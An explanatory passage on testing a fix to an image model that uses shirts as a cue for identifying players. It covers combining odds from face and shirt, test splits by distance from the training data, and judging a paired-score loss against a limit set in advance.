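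A model that ignores the shirt fails mostly on players whose faces are hard to see. If the face of a man at the far end of the pitch favours A over B by only 2 to 1, the shirt's 60 to 1 from the earlier calculation raises the odds for A to 120 to 1. Without the shirt, the odds stay at 2 to 1, and the model will get about a third of such pictures wrong. The first two rows of the test should therefore include both clear and blurred faces. After a good repair, the model follows a clear face even when the shirt conflicts with it, but still relies on the shirt when the face is blurred.

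Test images not used in training can differ from the training images in several ways, and the tester should report results for each separately. New photographs of a club from the training set are the easiest test. Shirts from other clubs are harder, and a different kind of cue, such as a stage costume or a flag, is harder still. If the repair is a prompt, its wording and examples also count as training material.

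The tester should also set the largest acceptable loss in advance, because a loss that isn't statistically significant may still be too large. In a test on 400 pictures of players in their own shirts, the repair might make 20 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, a loss of 2 percentage points. The formula for paired scores gives a 95% interval from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. If the limit is 3 points, the repair hasn't passed, and the tester needs more pictures before approving it.
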